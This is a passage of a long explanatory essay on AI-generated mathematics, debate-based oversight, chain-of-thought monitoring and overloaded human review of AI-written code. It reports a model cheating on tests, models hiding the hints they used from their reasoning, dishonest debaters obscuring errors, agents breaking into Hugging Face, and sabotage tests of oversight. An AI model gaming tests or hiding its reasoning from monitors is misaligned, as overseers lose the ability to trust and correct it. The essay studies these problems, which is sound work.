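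Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, expects people to keep checking whether statements and definitions match the intent of a paper, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). At the same meeting, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London pointed out that Lean's libraries lack much known mathematics. A model that formalises a new result may have to write the missing definitions, which people would then have to read too.

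The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes proof is a different problem, because a reader of the written proof may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests making the written and formal proofs easier to compare. Each notion in the written proof would correspond to one formal definition with the same name, and each lemma to one formal declaration. A person would still have to compare them, since matching names don't prove that the arguments match.

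A correct proof can also teach people very little. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. At the Stanford meeting, months before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had proposed judging a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". He calls the work of simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to earlier results "proof digestion".

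### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. It had given about 4,000 problems to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and grouped the results into 372 families. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

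The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Checking all 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician about 29 working years if each took two weeks, the time it took to notice the Navier–Stokes mismatch. Hundreds of specialists could share the work, but many of the problems are in fields that only a few people know well enough to check the results.

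Lean reduces this burden for part of the collection. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results in the first week. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a consistent share of about 42%. OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors.

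OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, and none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi (2026), that OpenAI's checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. That argument gets stronger as more people read the manuscripts, but few had read them when he made it. Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified.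 Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

The problems OpenAI's model failed to solve also matter for judging its successes. Suppose 3,600 of the 4,000 attempts produced a wrong proof, and OpenAI's checks passed 5% of those by mistake. About 180 false results would then have reached the collection, unless Lean caught them. The true rate could be much lower, but outsiders can't estimate it without knowing how OpenAI selected the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the unsolved problems. He expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

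### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no payment from AI companies and have no power over the companies' decisions.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out a week before OpenAI's release, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies continue, it wants them to provide enough information with each result for others to assess it. The table compares some of the group's requests with what OpenAI provided, drawing on OpenAI's statement, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and International Business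 Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| A repository that no AI company controls | Its own repository on GitHub |
| The model's name and the prompts | Neither |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| A chain of thought for each result, which may be summarised | Ten summaries |
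| Lean proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | The number it attempted |

Mowshowitz quotes one line of the prompt, which told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". OpenAI says it is looking for a repository run by the mathematical community and will improve the writing and citations in later releases.

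The group also asks companies to help pay for the work of understanding their results, with independent non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences. This funding could reduce the delay, but it can't quickly create more specialists.

Mathematicians are also reconsidering which work deserves credit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities reward people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. The usual rewards favour whoever proves a theorem first, so a young mathematician could spend a year explaining a machine's proof and get little credit for it when applying for a job. The report also recommends that authors take responsibility for a paper's claims even after a computer has checked them.

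### Checking since October

Some results have been useful before anyone fully understood them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his own work. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. If the proof is wrong, any work that depends on it will need repair too.

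By contrast, 72news.ru reports that researchers verified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month he announced it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said the proof rests on structures that people had built. Their familiarity may have made the proof easier to check, though she didn't say so.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. They later published the Lean code with an assessment.

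In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If he is right, Lean has correctly checked a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but readers can test this objection by comparing the theorem in the code with the official description, without reading 1,147 pages. He also reports that other groups used AI agents to write explanations of the proof from the Lean code within hours of its release.

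### Long answers impress judges

No program can check a medical diagnosis, a sales forecast or advice on a merger the way Lean checks a proof. People can ask another model to read the reasoning, but they then have to decide whether to trust its assessment. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, the response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination", but that doesn't settle whether the result is false.

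Judges also tend to favour long answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Does style matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) estimated how features of an answer's style predicted these votes, after allowing for the models' strength. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the next largest, which was for the number of lists. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because longer answers can contain more useful information.

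In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds no information. They took 23 answers that contained lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and added the reworded items to the original answers. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answers in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Better models may therefore resist crude padding, but subtler padding could still work on them.

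*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test, using a benchmark where one model grades another's answers against a fixed set. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of the comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be wordy. Dubois and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the result if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6% and brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those of human voters.

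People are more easily swayed by the number of arguments when they don't care much about the question. In 1984, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who believed the exam would not affect them found nine arguments more convincing than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. For students who expected to sit the exam, adding strong arguments made the case more convincing, and adding weak ones made it less so. A reviewer with hundreds of pages to approve before a deadline may well behave like the first group.

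### Information density and persuasion

The largest study of how models persuade people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain. Those in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the treatment groups' ratings with those of a control group.

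The researchers told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or asking about their views first. The most effective instruction, to provide as much information as possible, was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. They also used software to identify and check 466,769 factual claims. The number of claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

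It is reasonable to change your mind when given good evidence, so this result alone doesn't show that people judge badly. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o aimed to provide more information, the checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Participants had only a few minutes and couldn't check twenty claims as they arrived. The study doesn't prove that false claims persuaded them, because the same conversations also contained many true ones.

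A fast model makes this easier to exploit, since it can produce another fifty claims in the time a person takes to check one. An organisation could give each side of an argument the same word limit, but that doesn't help the judge decide which claims to check.

### Debate over one disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second model to help choose which part of the reasoning a human reads. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to read the part of the argument on which the models disagree.

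Suppose that an argument has a million elementary steps, arranged so that each claim rests on ten smaller claims. This gives six levels. A debate could then go as follows:

1. The first model states its main claim and the ten claims that support it.
2. The second model picks the one it considers false.
3. The first model supports that claim with ten smaller ones, and the second picks again.
4. After six rounds, they reach a single elementary step, and the judge checks it.

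The judge has seen 60 supporting claims instead of a million steps. If the ten claims below the main claim together imply it, and the main claim is false, at least one of the ten must be false. A critic who can recognise a false claim at each level will therefore lead the judge to an error. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks could correctly decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with modest memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

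Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a long story and quote from it, but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

Debate probably helps in that setting because a quotation can often settle the dispute. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also covered mathematics, programming and science questions, where the debaters were more skilled than the judge but had no text that the judge couldn't see. The results on these questions were mixed, and debate often did little better than letting the judge answer alone.

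### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a weakness in this method. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step.

Suppose, for example, that N is the product of two huge secret primes, and the dishonest debater claims that N is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Quick tests can show that N isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which. It has a one in ten chance of guessing right at each level, and a one in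 a million chance of guessing right six times in a row.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but many other questions have no such test. The judge also can't simply accept a claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a debate between two models as a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a smaller claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

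The estimator can now dispute the claim that N is prime without finding the error. It gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates imply that, on average, one of the ten ranges contains a factor, which contradicts the claim. The prover can win only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, but it hasn't located the factor either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

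The main condition is stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. Many correct arguments don't meet it. If all 1,000 steps of a proof have to be right, and the estimator gives each an independent 99.9% chance, the estimated chance that the whole proof is right is only 37%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every step, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how often such arguments exist for the questions people want answered. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, and it still needs testing with trained models.

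### Will people still be able to read the reasoning?

Debate tests the argument a model presents. A supervisor may also want to read the chain of thought that came before it, which can reveal intentions that the final answer leaves out. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. For two common forms of cheating, a second model caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions.

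A later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measured how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Longer reasoning generally made this easier. A smaller model that thinks for longer could sometimes match the ability of a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. However, this uses more computation, so a company would have to pay for the extra safety.

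However, longer reasoning isn't necessarily more honest. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time. Its chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out a hint it had used and about 1,440 when they mentioned it. This finding and OpenAI's can both be true, because OpenAI compared different amounts of thinking, whereas Anthropic compared honest and dishonest answers.

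Training a model to write less, as Nvidia did with DLER, may remove text that monitors rely on. Little is lost if the missing text was only repetition. But a reward for short, correct answers does nothing to preserve sentences that a supervisor would have found useful, and Nvidia's accuracy results can't show whether any were removed.

Other methods replace written reasoning with vectors, the long lists of numbers that a model normally computes to choose each token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to skip choosing a token and take the vector itself as its next input. On a planning task, it got 97.0% of the problems right in about 14 steps, whereas written reasoning got 77.5% right with 49 tokens. On school mathematics, it was faster than written reasoning but less accurate (34.1% compared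 with 42.9%). A vector can hold several possible next steps at once, which probably helps with planning. But a supervisor checking this reasoning has to interpret thousands of numbers instead of reading sentences.

*HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the long chain of thought in another way. A second network reads the question and adjusts a small part of the main model before it answers, changing about 90,000 parameters in a model with 600 million. The adjusted model then writes a short solution without thinking at length. The method helps most when there is almost no time to think, and Kim and colleagues tested it on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The user can still read the short solution, but part of the work happens in the adjustment, which nobody can read.

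These experiments show that shorter waits can give developers a reason to abandon written reasoning, but not that companies will do so in their leading models. OpenAI stated in 2026 that the reasoning of its newer models had become harder to monitor.

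## Can people supervise systems that work faster than they can review?

Even if models keep writing their reasoning in plain English, somebody needs time to read it. Suppose a team can properly review 100 software changes per day, and AI tools raise the number arriving to 209. If the reviewers keep spending as long on each change as before, the backlog grows by 109 changes per day. After 20 working days, 2,180 changes are waiting, which is almost 22 days of work. If they clear the queue every day instead, each change gets less of their attention:

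100 ÷ 209 ≈ 48% of what it got before

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on fields such as patent examination and court filings, gives the condition for proper review:

number of items × time needed per item ≤ reviewers' available time

When a team doesn't meet this condition, the number of missed faults can grow faster than the number of changes. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault, and reviewers with enough time catch 60% of the faults. With 100 changes per day, they catch three faults and miss two. With 209 changes per day, there are about ten faults. If the share they catch falls in proportion to the attention they can give each change, from 60% to 29%, they still catch three but miss more than seven, and a manager who counts only the faults they catch would not see the increase.

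The real decline may be gentler, because a reviewer can spot an obvious fault quickly. But having less time does seem to make reviews worse. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who got less time per application when they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### A company that doubled its output

The figure of 209 is based on a real company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limits. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests per month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

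Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the researchers compared each developer's output with that person's earlier output and with that of the person's coworkers in the same month. Based on these comparisons, they attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to the AI tools.

The firm also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

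| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests per month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Changes that people discussed took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the firm kept up by letting work bypass human review, not by having people review faster.

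The quality figures partly ease the worry. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes didn't rise. Developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so these figures would miss an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

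### Fewer comments per line

Reviewers of open-source AI projects also write fewer comments per line of code than they did in early 2024. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares merged pull requests from 224 organisations in early 2024, when no AI use was detectable, with those from the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many comments per thousand lines as changes in early 2024, and changes with no detectable AI use received 46% as many.

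Over the same period, however, the typical regular contributor began submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may be working as hard as before but with much more code to cover. AI-written code can also be wordier, in which case each line needs less discussion.

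People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was usually about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave every contributor equal weight. Human review was rarest for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, with at least 300 merged in one quarter. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout.

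Results differ in other studies of how closely people look at AI-written code in open-source projects. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments, on average, than those written by people. Projects differ in how many reviewers they have, and reviewers may be more suspicious of a pull request openly submitted by an agent than of one from a colleague who used AI without saying so.

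### Do reviewers understand what they approve?

A reviewer has to understand code to find subtle faults in it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still gain that understanding when AI helps them. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

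In Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the average scores were 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin's best-scoring group, which let it write the code and then questioned it about the result, averaged 86% and took 24 minutes, about as long as people who worked alone. But these groups were very small and the developers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better programmers. The experiment also covers about an hour of learning with an old model, and nobody knows how years of reviewing AI-written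 code affect an expert.

Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough automation bias. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. They must watch a system that usually works, then step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Naito cites research showing that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of those errors. A more accurate model can therefore be harder to supervise, because someone who has just approved 500 correct changes has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

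Explaining the machine's output to people has often failed to reduce automation bias, according to Naito. Accountability may work better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias.

Fatigue could have a similar effect. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) describes engineers who tire from comparing many plausible suggestions and switching between writing requests and checking answers. This evidence is thin because it comes mainly from eight sources, seven of them blogs and other practitioner writing. Fatigue could explain the growing number of silent approvals at He and colleagues' firm, but so could justified trust. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may also leave no comment.

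### Inside the laboratories

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The company warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened.

A later Anthropic post puts the number of agents running at once on one of its platforms at about 30,000. If each writes about 11 tokens per second, the rough average for the Bun port, together they produce:

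30,000 agents × 11 tokens per second = 330,000 tokens per second

330,000 × 0.75 ≈ 250,000 words per second

At an average reading speed of about four words per second, some 62,000 people would have to read around the clock to keep up with what these agents write. Much of it is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but people can still look at only a tiny part of the whole.

Some staff say they now read little or none of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first had written. He thought people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been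 up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and neither company has published figures on how well its staff understand the code they approve.

An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take people to work out what fast agents have done. From 11 to 13 July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents attacked and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to go through them. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

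### Supervising by samples and results

Most supervisors have never reviewed all the work they oversee. Accountants check a sample of a company's transactions, factories test a few items from each batch, and a hospital director judges a surgical department largely by its patients' outcomes. Programmers rarely read the machine code compiled from their programs. In the Bun port, Sumner relied on automatic tests because no one could have read everything the agents wrote. From this point of view, the firm in He and colleagues' study did what growing organisations normally do, and its steady merge and revert rates suggest that this caused no immediate harm.

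This is a good argument when faults are common or show up quickly. Copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a small random sample should soon reveal a recurring one. If a quarter of all changes are defective, a random sample of 17 will include at least one defective change 99% of the time.

Sampling is much less effective against a rare fault that can cause serious harm. Suppose one change in 10,000 would expose customers' data. A team that picks 48% of changes at random and reviews them perfectly will still miss that change more than half the time. Judging by results has a similar weakness when the harm appears late. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in AI research code can end up inside a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect, and that developers may have to retrain the model to remove it.

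A compiler does one well-defined job by fixed rules, so its past behavior is a good guide to its future behavior. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint focused on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose models lack this advantage because people can ask them in words to do almost anything. A good record on one task is therefore, in their view, a poor guide to how a model will do on the next.

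If AI made fewer errors, that could make up for less thorough review, but the error rate would have to fall a long way. In the example with 209 changes per day, the share of faulty changes would have to drop from 5% to about 1.3% to keep the number of missed faults at two. Such a drop is possible. Anthropic said in June that many of its staff considered Claude's code about as good as human code, and that it expected the code to be better within the year. Naito replies that where mistakes are severe or irreversible, what matters is the number of serious failures, which can rise even as the error rate falls.

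### Review by risk

A team short of time can focus on the changes that could do the most damage. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB recommends this for banks in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. A large transfer to a new recipient might need a person's judgement, while an agent that only assembles documents might not. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for tokens. MongoDB sells software to firms adopting AI, so it benefits if they automate more, but the cost of oversight is a real reason to be selective.

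Suppose a fifth of the 209 changes in the earlier example are high-risk. Reviewers could spend the usual amount of time on each of those 42 and still have about 35% of that time for each of the other 167. This is a better use of the same hours, provided the team can tell which changes are high-risk.

People often can't tell how risky a change is by looking at it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. A team that sorted changes by how risky they looked might have approved it without close review. Naito identifies a more general problem with sorting changes by content. If people do the sorting, they use up the time they were trying to save, and if an AI does it, people never see the changes it wrongly marks as safe.

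Fixed rules avoid some of this. A team can require human approval for any change to payments, passwords or data deletion, whatever the change appears to do. Gəruslu suggests that senior engineers review any AI-written code that affects security or the overall design of a system. The objection is that senior engineers are few, and every such rule gives them more to review.

### AI reviewers and summaries

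AI reviewers can read as fast as other models write. Anthropic's automated reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. In a test on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, bugs that Anthropic's engineers had missed.

If an AI reviewer caught a third of the faults that people miss in the earlier example, the number getting through would fall from about 7.4 per day to about 5. That is useful, but still two and a half times the original two. A better reviewer could close the gap, but the team would need to know what share of the missed faults it caught.

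Someone therefore has to check the AI reviewer's work. If the same model wrote the code, it may miss a fault because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. Naito also argues that a person who signs off on an AI's verdict without checking it has certified something that nobody has reviewed. Academic publishing offers some examples of how this can go wrong. Naito cites estimates that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 without human help. At two other conferences in 2025, about one accepted paper in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

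Teams can measure an AI reviewer by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a harder version that Chan and others propose for AI companies, in which a model is instructed to sabotage a research project to see whether the company's usual oversight catches it. Such tests take much less human time than reading everything, but a good result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

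A person who reads a one-page summary of a day's work by a thousand agents can't tell from it what the model left out. Selsam worries that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A reader can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the summary's claims against the original logs.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the code. Their comprehension audits, which no company has yet tried, would work like this:

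1. Independent auditors inside an AI company choose a piece of research or engineering, sometimes at random and sometimes because it looks poorly understood.
2. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, too soon for the team to cram. It might last 90 minutes.
4. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers.
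5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team understood that work. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its right to release anything. Someone on the team would have to understand each important part of the design, but nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry knows. If the only expert on a system left, the remaining team would have about two months to learn how it works, or they would have to stop building on it.

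Audits like these would address the loss of understanding that Shen and Tamkin measured. Expecting to be questioned might also lead people to check more, as accountability did in Mosier's experiment. A company could learn whether understanding was slipping overall by auditing a small sample of its work.

The more common a problem is, the smaller the sample needed to detect it. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if teams would fail 25% of all audits, 17 audits per quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure. If teams would fail only 5%, 17 audits would find one just 58% of the time.

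An audit also can't show that the work is correct, because a team might understand its code thoroughly but share a mistaken belief about it, or barely understand code that happens to be flawless. Auditors need to be as expert as the people they question, and few people outside the companies are. Auditors paid by the company may also be reluctant to block an important release. Bodkin and colleagues suggest external oversight and mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work.

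### Slower or fewer agents

A company could also limit its agents to what its people can review. Naito's analysis gives a reason to prefer this to hiring. If review capacity stays constant and the load grows by the same percentage every year:

years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

A review team working at half capacity will fall behind in 2.6 years if its load grows by 30% per year. Doubling the number of reviewers adds another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% instead would give the original team about five years. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled in a year. If that growth continued, doubling the reviewers would add less than eight months.

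The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of constant growth. Growth would slow if the firm ran out of useful things to build, and Naito's model covers fields where anyone can submit material, unlike a company's private code. Submissions have already surged in some of those open fields. In 2026, after such a surge, a major archive of scientific preprints limited each person to two submissions per month. Japan's patent office received 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in November, an increase that the trade press linked to AI.

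A company that limits how many changes its agents can make gives up much of the speed it bought them for. In the example, a limit of 100 changes per day would cancel the entire gain. A company might accept that for its payment system but not for an internal website. It could also have the agents use the spare time to make each change easier to review, for instance by splitting it into smaller parts or writing better tests. Competitors without a limit would deliver sooner, so a voluntary limit is hard to keep.

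Slowing agents down also gives people more time to stop them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. They also point out that a company can fully control only its own agents. If its slow purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's fast one, the supplier still sets part of the pace.

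### The duty in Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and policing. The EU is still phasing in these rules. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, monitor how they operate, and detect and deal with problems.

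Naito argues that this duty assumes overseers have time to examine what they approve. A company could appoint a qualified person, give them a clear screen and a stop button, and send them 209 cases a day when they can properly examine only 100. Bodkin and colleagues add that the law doesn't specify how much the overseer must understand.

An overloaded overseer may be worse than none if other people become less careful because they assume someone is checking. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. Better staffing would not be enough for Relins and Birks, who want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence that they can use it safely.

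Even a vague duty of oversight has some value. It gives an overseer legal grounds to ask for more time, and a regulator grounds to ask how many cases each person handles. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much human review they do and how thorough it is, alongside their targets for output. They also want companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. A regulator who asked for those figures could distinguish an overseer with 100 cases from one with 209.

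## Does faster machine reasoning speed up decisions, and is that good?

A bank that checks payments for fraud can use a faster model to decide sooner with the same amount of reasoning, or to reason more in the same time. According to OpenAI's August figures, GPT-5.6 Sol takes 278 seconds to write 15,000 tokens at Standard speed and 20 seconds on Ultrafast. The bank could decide more than four minutes earlier, or give the model about 208,000 tokens of reasoning in the original 278 seconds. Competition tends to push organisations towards deciding sooner.

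### Why rivals stop waiting for people

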